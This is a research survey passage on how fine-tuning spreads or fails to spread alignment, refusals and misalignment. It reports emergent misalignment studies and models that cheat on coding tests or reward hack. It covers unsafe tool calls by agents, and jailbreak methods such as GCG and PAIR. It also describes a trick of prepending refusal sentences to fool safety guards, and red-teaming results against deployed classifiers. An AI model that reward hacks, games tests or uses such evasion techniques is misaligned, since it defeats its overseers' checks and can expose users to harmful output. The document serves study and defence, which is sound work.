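Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without referring to the size of the pretraining set. Fine-tuning lowers the probability of whatever the model currently tends to write and raises the probability of the new data. Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned response, and let c₊ and c₋ measure how concentrated its aligned and misaligned responses are on a few wordings. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound is proportional to

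−a·c₊ + (1 − a)·c₋

If a model refuses 90% of the time in nearly the same words, with c₊ = 0.5 and c₋ = 0.1, this comes to −0.44, which pushes the model away from refusing. If it complies 90% of the time and the two concentrations are swapped, it comes to +0.44, which pushes the model back towards refusing. Pretraining has no special role, and misaligned models can rebound too. The full formula adds the effect of the new data, which may be stronger than the rebound, and assumes that the way training on one text affects another stays roughly constant.

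This theory also predicts that a model will relearn alignment faster than it first learned it, even after later training has hidden most of the effect. Huang and colleagues observed faster relearning in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of generated text. Guo and colleagues' repair with ten safety examples is consistent with this, but they did not compare it with teaching a model to refuse for the first time.

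## Experiments on where trained values and refusals carry over

The behaviour a model learns from one set of prompts may extend to others. Researchers have studied this most closely for emergent misalignment, where the behaviour that spreads is bad. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect medical advice, a model may make extreme sexist claims or describe AIs as superior to people. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result.

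### Why narrow training has broad effects

A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice narrowly, by behaving badly only when giving medical advice, or generally, by behaving badly on every subject. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why fine-tuning tends to produce the general kind of model.

In an early version of the experiments, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time and bad medical advice about 60% of the time. Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine. Broad misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with less than that the model learned neither behaviour well. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on other subjects was the most effective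 way to confine it. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. By contrast, the KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested covered only the fine-tuning data.

The researchers then compared the two solutions. The general one reached a lower training loss with a smaller change to the weights. For a change of a given size, it also had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. To measure robustness, they mixed the learned weights x with noise y at right angles to them:

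x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

Here ε sets the amount of noise and has nothing to do with privacy. At any noise level, the training loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. When the penalty was removed and training continued, models that had already learned the narrow solution reverted to the general one.

Soligo and colleagues call the general solution "more stable", but they measured parameter robustness. To measure algorithmic stability, they would have had to replace some of the 6,000 examples, retrain and compare the results.

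The two kinds of stability are related, but we can't infer one from the other. Suppose a model has a single weight, and moving it a distance r from its best value raises the average training loss by ½μr². A small μ means a flat minimum and high parameter robustness. Replacing one of n examples changes the slope of the average loss by at most 2L/n, where L is again the limit on the size of each example's gradient. The best value therefore moves by up to about 2L/(μn). With L = 1 and n = 6,000, that is 0.0003 for μ = 1 and 0.03 for μ = 0.01. The flatter solution tolerates noise better, but its weight can move a hundred times as far when one example changes. Hardt and colleagues' bound for strongly convex losses, 2L²/(μn), depends on μ in the same way. Flat solutions may also have smaller gradients, which would reduce how far the weight can move.

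Algorithmic stability also relates to which of the two solutions training finds. If training strongly favours the general one, replacing one of 6,000 examples will hardly ever change which solution it finds. Training would then be algorithmically stable in this respect and would reliably produce a misaligned model. The reversion after the penalty was removed is consistent with this. With very little data, single examples may matter more. Using LoRA to train a model repeatedly on about four examples produced the narrow solution, but using five sometimes produced the general one.

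Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. They found no run with clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Across most of their models and datasets, lower training loss on the narrow task went with more misalignment elsewhere.

These results help explain a known pattern. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues caution that their measures lack strong theoretical grounding and that they have not tested whether the measures can predict how a new model will generalise.

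### Which prompts the training affects

The stability parameter β is a single number for all prompts, so it cannot indicate which unfamiliar prompts a behaviour will carry over to. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a measure that partly predicts this. They averaged the model's internal activations on the training prompts before fine-tuning, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from this average. After fine-tuning the model on harmful data, they had an AI judge score its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

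The closer a prompt was to the harmful training data, the more evil the model's answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 similarly distant prompts before calculating the correlation, and reported results from the model layer that gave the best ones.

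The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much broad misalignment as the advice versions. The test questions asked for advice or opinions, so the advice versions were closer to them.

Ordinary tests can also miss misalignment that appears when prompts resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the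 time. The rate was 25% when the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as a Python string.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that the interleaving Kaczér and colleagues tested is also a form of data mixing, so a model trained this way may still show some misalignment on prompts that resemble the harmful examples. A developer who doesn't know which examples were harmful would have trouble guessing which prompts to test.

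Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, which barely changed their meaning. The average evilness score for the same question still varied by 52 to 74 points depending on the tokens. Distance from the training data hardly predicted this variation. A direction in the activations that the researchers fitted to earlier scores predicted it better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

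*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but it traces most of this effect to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. Once the researchers matched the lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the model. A quick repair, such as the one Guo and colleagues achieved with ten safety examples, may therefore depend partly on superficial features of the examples.

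### From conversation to action

Developers have long trained models to refuse mainly in conversation, but many models now also act as agents that search the web, run code or call other software tools. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack, or get credit for a task without doing it properly, in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses in production. The models became broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests.

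*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap for refusals. It used 384 harmful requests in three versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message to a model with tools that added pressure to comply. The tools could transfer money, retrieve patient records or change grades. Simple rules classified a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or skipped a required approval. The last two columns of the table cover only the requests that the model had refused in chat.

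| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call with tools and pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

With tools and no added pressure, Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all those calls were unsafe, so its low rate does not mean that it used tools safely. A system prompt with safety reminders reduced Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. The requests in the versions with tools also named particular tools, so their wording may explain part of the difference from the versions without tools.

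Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in a direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. The signal along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) also found that a similar signal was weaker when the same model received the same request in an agent format. But the weaker signal is only part of the explanation, because when Gupta and colleagues restored it to its level in chat, this prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, and mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

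Algorithmic stability has little bearing on the gap between chat and agent results, because both tests use the same trained model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside software that turns them into scientific assistants, without any further training. An attack counted as successful if any of three attempts worked. With GPT-5.2, DrugAgent raised the attack success rate by 70 percentage points, ChemToolAgent raised it by 18, and STELLA left it unchanged. DrugAgent harmed more than the model's refusals, as it also lowered accuracy on a test of scientific knowledge by 34 points.

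Refusals trained on text sometimes carry over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes fine-tuning several models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which involved tools. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the model then called the search tool for fewer harmful requests and still handled harmless ones. The same training did not transfer cleanly in other models, and the study used only one seed for each.

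Safety training directly on agentic tasks may be more reliable. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), models kept 84% of the safety gains from this training after they were further trained for helpfulness. The experiment tested whether safety persists through further training, not whether it transfers to a new setting, but it suggests that agentic safety can last once the training data cover it.

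### Attacks left out of training

Training a jailbreak defence on some attacks and testing it on others can measure transfer more systematically. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) left a model's weights fixed and learned when to strengthen or weaken some of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The harmful training prompts were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and prompts from GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes it comply.

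The table shows how often the OpenChat-3.5 model rejected each kind of attack. Half of the training examples in each column were harmful.

| Attack | In training data? | No defence | 30 examples | 120 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests | Yes | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Yes | 49% | 74% | 94% |
| GCG | Yes | 35% | 95% | 99% |
| Five other gradient-based attacks, average | No | 41% | 95% | 98% |
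| PAIR | No | 30% | 82% | 92% |

With 30 examples, the model rejected the five new gradient-based attacks more often than the human-written jailbreaks it had trained on. These five attacks resemble GCG, and one extends it. PAIR is less similar because it uses another language model to rewrite requests in ordinary language. The defence worked less well against PAIR, although it still helped a great deal. Whether an attack appeared in the training data is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar it is.

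A model can also reject most attacks because it has learned a rule that is far too broad. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of OpenChat on the 120 examples, it rejected nearly every attack, including unfamiliar ones, but gave helpful answers to only 11% of harmless prompts. With their own defence, that figure was 97%. If they had tested only attacks, both methods would have seemed to teach the model to recognise them.

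### A wrong rule that fits the training data

Many developers use a separate classifier, or safety guard, to check a model's responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences such as "I cannot fulfill your request" into harmful responses, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether the guard's verdict changed. They found that guards may treat the wording of a refusal as evidence that a response is harmless.

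One source of the problem is the training data. In WildGuardMix, a popular training set for guard models, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of those refusals are labelled "unharmful". A guard model can fit these examples by classifying the content or by detecting refusal phrases.

The table shows the share of harmful responses whose verdict changed to harmless after the researchers added at least one of three sentences to the beginning. One of the control sentences was "The capital of France is Paris".

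| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard originally detected 67% of the harmful responses, and adding refusal sentences could make it miss more than half of those. The effect grew with more complete refusals. "I cannot" changed the verdict on 4.6% of responses, and the full sentence changed it on 21.4%. The effect also appeared in guards from other developers, who have not disclosed their training data.

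Making the algorithm more stable would not remove this rule. If all 10,651 refusals in the training set support it, replacing one with a harmful response that contains a refusal should make little difference, and even less with a more stable algorithm. Testing on fresh data from the same source would not reveal the mistake either, because that data would contain almost no harmful responses with refusals in them. The guard could have a small generalization gap and still fail whenever a model apologises before giving dangerous instructions.

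Correcting the rule takes better coverage, and a few counterexamples may not be enough. GR-Train has 114 refusals labelled "harmful", out of 19,750, and guards trained on it still made the mistake. Aegis2's training data includes 5,200 added safe responses that explain dangers, offer other help or change the subject, which made refusal phrases a less reliable sign of safety. The Aegis2 guards were hardly affected, although they differ from the others in more than their data.

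This shortcut could also distort research on refusals. Obidov and colleagues used WildGuard to decide whether a model had rejected an attack, and it might misclassify a response that apologises and then complies. They compared its labels with a person's on 540 responses and found 97% agreement, so the effect on their results is probably small. The effect could be larger in studies without such a check.

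### Runs that differ only by chance

Feng and colleagues' guards share a mistake, but models trained on the same data can also make different mistakes. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same data each time and varied only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and other chance elements. Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second doesn't follow from the first, it ranged from 0% to 66%. D'Amour and colleagues later called this problem underspecification, because the training data and method leave more than one behaviour possible.

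*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) extends the finding to attacks on language models. It also cites evidence that runs can diverge even with every seed fixed, because some computations on modern hardware are not exactly repeatable. Still, jailbreaks that are hard to use against one model tend to be hard to use against others.

How much models vary across random seeds depends on the measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned five copies of each model on the same harmless data. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the copies. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, so the seed mattered much less than whether the model was fine-tuned.

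Dubiński and colleagues found that models varied far more on an unfamiliar prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching facts about Adolf Hitler's life, with a system prompt about playing unexpected characters. With no system prompt at test time, nearly all the resulting models claimed to be Hitler rarely or never. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never did and others did up to 90% of the time.

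*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports both patterns in one experiment. Three runs of the same fine-tuning all produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek and at a similar length, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change the researchers made to the data or training recipe. They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 runs of each version, far more than most of the studies in the previous section used.

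None of this contradicts a small β, because uniform stability compares averages over the algorithm's random choices. An algorithm that tosses a coin to choose between two fixed models is perfectly stable, even though its runs can behave in opposite ways.

The average can also stay the same while individual runs change. Replacing an example might turn the model from seed 7 from bad to good and the model from seed 8 from good to bad. A developer who releases only the model from seed 7 would see a large change that β does not measure. TV stability and differential privacy allow this too, since they compare how likely different models are over all seeds.

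Chance in pretraining also affects how well a fine-tuned model generalizes. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took seven models with different pretraining seeds and fine-tuned each one 14 times. The pretraining seed explained 90% of the variation in how well the models generalized. The seven were chosen to cover a wide range of results, which raises this figure, but the pretraining seed also mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in a random sample of 43. Models with a lower pretraining loss tended to generalize better, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.41). The theory in the earlier sections treats the starting model as fixed, so the stability of fine-tuning cannot explain this variation.

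### Inductive bias and pretrained character

The importance of pretraining seeds supports a different explanation of transfer, based on inductive bias. On this view, pretraining makes some rules easier to learn than others, and fine-tuning tends to select the easiest rule that fits its data. Soligo and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, because they found that the general solution achieves a lower loss with a smaller change to the weights.

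One version of the explanation is that a pretrained model has read about many kinds of people, so training it on bad advice may teach it to act like someone who gives bad advice, with that person's other traits as well. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared training on incorrect advice about health, careers and car maintenance with training on answers about the same subjects written in the voice of an evil character. The evil answers produced much more misalignment on other subjects, while the incorrect advice produced almost none and did more damage to general knowledge. But the evil answers displayed malice more openly, so the experiment does not show that models trained only on mistakes infer a character.

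Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that removing refusals in a narrow domain can also cause broad misalignment. This fits the idea that a model's refusals on different subjects share a common basis, which may or may not be a character.

Li and colleagues dispute the character account. If every misaligned model had adopted the same evil character, we might expect similar changes in their activations. The directions associated with misalignment were similar for models trained on bad medical and financial advice (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. When they told models to act evil, the models' answers did not vary consistently with distance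 from the training data. Their own account still relies on pretraining, because the distances come from the model before fine-tuning.

Unlike stability, these explanations predict that the same fine-tuning data will have different effects on models with different pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with small models and artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. When models were fine-tuned on the misaligned version of a hard task, the effect spread further to other tasks if the pretraining data had contained more of the misaligned versions. The ratio of the effect on other tasks to the effect on the fine-tuned task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

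Another prediction is that some of the pattern of misalignment is visible before fine-tuning begins. Zhang and colleagues used the activations of models that had not yet had any harmful training to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. The fine-tuning data and chance could account for much of the rest.

What a behaviour implies about the model should also affect how it generalizes. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned on unrelated tests. When a system prompt described cheating as acceptable during training (inoculation prompting), models still learned to cheat but were about as well aligned as models that never had. Algorithmic stability limits the effect of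 replacing one training example, but the prompt appeared in every example, so stability puts no useful limit on the prompt's effect. An account based on what cheating implies about the model does predict the difference.

The same study also shows how uncertain such predictions are. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny tried to change the meaning of cheating by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented it as helpful to developers. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Other documents did link cheating to particular ethical views, which the models expressed after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that adding a new association is easier than overriding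 one established in pretraining.

To compare stability and inductive bias directly as explanations of how refusals generalize, an experiment would keep the English training examples and the algorithm fixed and change only the pretrained model. If inductive bias explains the generalization, refusal rates in Zulu should depend on how each pretrained model represents Zulu requests. A small β, which means high stability, is compatible with an average Zulu refusal rate of 95% for one model and 5% for another.

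## Evidence from red-teaming and deployed systems

Developers usually test a defence against jailbreaks on a published set of harmful prompts, but a good result there can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences. Two of them had attack success rates as low as 1% on a fixed benchmark but above 95% under adaptive search.

A gap like this could have three causes. The developers may have trained on the benchmark, or tried many versions of the defence and kept whichever scored best, so that the score overstates how well the defence works even on prompts of the same kind. Later prompts may be of a different kind. Or an attacker may keep trying until something works, which a low average failure rate does not prevent.

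Algorithmic stability, through the transfer theorem, addresses only overfitting to the benchmark. How much it helps against red-teamers therefore depends partly on how much of the gap between benchmark and red-team performance comes from reusing the benchmark.

### How much reuse inflates scores

The best early evidence comes from image classification, where researchers had compared models on the same test sets for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

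They divided each drop into an adaptivity gap (from reuse), a distribution gap (from differences between the old and new images) and sampling error, which was only about one point. If reuse explained the rest, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because researchers had tuned them for longer on the old set. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

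Small differences in the images mattered far more. The ImageNet team had paid workers to confirm what each picture showed, and Recht and colleagues did the same. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set when they picked the images that the most workers agreed on, but 12 points lower when they matched the original level of agreement. All the images came from the same website and had correct labels.

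Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test set might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the trend intact. Ruling that out requires a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, routinely splits its test sets into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public score after each submission but their private score only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Any overfitting typically inflated the public score by less than one percentage point of accuracy, even among the top submissions.

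A determined competitor could overfit the public test set much more than that. The most popular of the accuracy competitions had 35,247 submissions and a public test set of 249,344 examples. If the labels were yes or no, someone who used that many submissions for random guesses and combined them by majority vote, as in the filter example, would score about 62% on the public set with a true accuracy of 50%. In the actual competition, public and private scores were almost identical.

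Among the exceptions in the Kaggle data, one competition had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000, but they came from the brain recordings of seven people, so far fewer were independent. In a third, the split was not random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows more competitions with wide gaps, including one on brain tumours whose public and private test sets appear to have been very different.

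Newer results on ordinary tuning match the early ones. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and, against usual practice, chose settings such as the learning rate on the test set. They compared this with choosing from the same 30 candidates on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set made no difference in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods chose the same candidate. In 20 of 24 combinations of model type and benchmark, the average gain from tuning on the test set was smaller than the normal variation between runs. But they never tried more than 100 candidates at a time, and a safety team that tests every change to a filter could soon exceed that.

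### Whether this still holds for language models

A language model can also train on a test set directly, because popular benchmarks are widely available on the web. In that case, the stability of the training algorithm matters, rather than that of the program that reports scores. Ordinary pretraining has no useful guarantee of stability.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested for overfitting to a well-known benchmark with 1,205 new problems that people wrote to resemble it. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse fairly consistently. The leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

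In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A model can therefore score lower on a new test because the test is faulty, and the drop would look just like overfitting to the old test.

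Keeping the questions secret solves only part of the problem, because each published score reveals a little about them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If 10,000 systems each had an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the best would score about 69% by luck. Real systems make many of the same mistakes, which makes lucky outliers less extreme.

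One explanation for the reassuring Kaggle results, due to Blum and Hardt, is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because a model can set a record under one weighting of the criteria and not under another. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k to stay reliable over k submissions. Once the number of criteria is of order log k, the test set must grow with √k, the same rate as for answering arbitrary adaptive questions.

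Allouah and Duchi then deliberately gamed four language-model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions and a majority vote, and measured how much scores on the reused questions exceeded scores on held-out ones. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the gap at the 90th percentile of trials averaged 4.1 points. When it showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the gap averaged 8.4 points, and in 95% of trials the gamed system ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. Safety tests may be more vulnerable than most because they often report refusals separately by topic and language, along with refusals of harmless requests.

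The early finding therefore still holds for people who tune models in ordinary ways, but it is weaker for models that may have trained on the test set. Talwar (2026) studies the latter case in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, assuming that nothing is known about how the model was trained and that the evaluator sees only its outputs on the old test set. Under these assumptions, accurate evaluation is possible only if a small number of inputs make up most of the distribution. A transit agency's chatbot might meet this condition because so many passengers ask the price of a monthly pass, and a correct answer matters whether or not the chatbot memorised it. Jailbreaks are much less likely to meet it, since attackers have a strong incentive to write new prompts.

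Even so, the measured effects of reuse are all far smaller than 94 points, so reuse probably explains little of the gap that Nasr and colleagues found, except for any defence that had memorised the benchmark's prompts.

### Safety tests with new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety classifiers on prompts from public datasets and on 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts, though Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 points.

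The 57-point drop is too large to be due to chance, since a sample of 145 has a margin of error of about 8 points. Young suggests that the classifiers' developers may have trained them on the public prompts. That could well explain part of the drop, but the new prompts also differ in style, so distribution shift may have contributed too. To separate the two effects, Young would have needed unpublished prompts from the same sources as the public ones.

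Distribution shift is easier to recognise in *PsychoSafe* (2026), which fine-tuned a model to give psychologically informed refusals. The model learned to refuse well on prompts like those in its training data, but on 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a separate benchmark, its refusal rate fell from 59.0% to 17.0%. Overfitting to a test set would make the score on that set too high, so it can't explain this drop. A system prompt without fine-tuning raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 13.2% to 24.0%.

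### What sustained expert testing finds

Since 2025, developers and public institutes have published results from people who spent many hours trying to break deployed or nearly deployed systems. The results mostly concern universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer most harmful requests in some domain.

Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The company invited the public to try to get past its defences on eight levels of forbidden questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

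*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The paper counts a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
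| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage version, cheaper to run | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

The newer designs look about twice as strong, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable per query, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities in the second. Red-teamers also took longer to find a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the second system. They found four such strategies against the oldest system, after 27 hours on average, and one against the second, after 100 hours.

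Nobody in the bounty programme found such a strategy against the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the same classifiers therefore depended on who was searching and with what tools. A final version was tested for more than 1,700 hours, and nobody found a strategy that got highly detailed answers to all eight questions. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation, so its strength did not come from blocking more harmless conversations.

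The UK's AI Security Institute tests systems from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, but that the effort required had grown. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert effort on one leading system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours on another released six months later, which required a new jailbreak. Both jailbreaks got answers to a high proportion of harmful requests. A test that reported only whether the experts succeeded would have missed the improvement.

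Protection was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found that systems sometimes answered harmful requests without a jailbreak, even in a category their developers had tried to protect. More capable models were hardly any more robust (R² = 0.097), and AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defences. Companies have concentrated their defences on a few subjects, so the uneven protection seems to reflect what those defences cover more than algorithmic stability.

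### Low failure rates over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A failure rate of 0.1% sounds low, but over 1,000 attempts it gives an attacker about a 63% chance.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
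| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose one attacker in 100 succeeds on 10% of attempts and the others never succeed. The average rate is still 0.1%, but only 1% of the attackers succeed within 1,000 attempts. Unequal skill can only lower the average chance of at least one success, so 63% is the maximum if nobody learns between attempts. Red-teamers do learn from the replies, and can exceed that maximum by a wide margin. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse or publish it, after which nearly every attempt may succeed until the developer fixes the problem.

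A developer could not use the queries-per-vulnerability figures above as probabilities in the formula, because they average over early attempts, from which the red-teamers learned, and later attempts, in which they applied what they had learned.

Low failure rates also take a lot of testing to establish. If a test finds no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of attempts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts without a failure, and 0.001% takes 300,000, roughly the number of chats in Anthropic's public challenge. The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test.

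A company can limit the number of attempts instead. If it closed an account after 20 blocked attempts, an attacker with a 0.1% chance each time would succeed on about 2% of accounts, though using 50 accounts would bring the chance of at least one success back to 63%. Anthropic describes several broadly similar measures, including a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, contractors who watch public forums and black markets for them, and rapid responses when one appears. These measures shorten the time a jailbreak stays useful and are unrelated to how the model generalizes.

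### Measuring the causes separately

A developer could separate the effects of reuse, shift and search by scoring one finished system in four ways. The table uses invented failure rates to show how the comparison works.

| Test | Failure rate | Cause of the increase over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reused test set | 1% | |
| Fresh prompts from the same source | 1.5% | Reuse |
| Prompts from a new source | 12% | Distribution shift |
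| Adaptive search, starting from the new-source prompts | 90% | Search for the worst case |

Young's experiment roughly corresponds to the first and third rows, while Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed test with adaptive search. Safety studies tend to lack the second row. To fill it, the developer has to set prompts aside at random before anyone uses the rest, because Recht and colleagues' experience suggests that nobody can recreate a source exactly afterwards. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has such a design, with a public validation set, a hidden test set of 500 questions and another 672 in reserve in case the hidden ones leak. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the hidden ones has probably trained on the public ones.

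The comparison also requires many fresh prompts. With 1,000 in each of the first two rows, chance alone could produce a difference of about one point, so a gap of half a point could not be distinguished from chance. With 10,000 in each, the difference due to chance shrinks to about 0.3 points.

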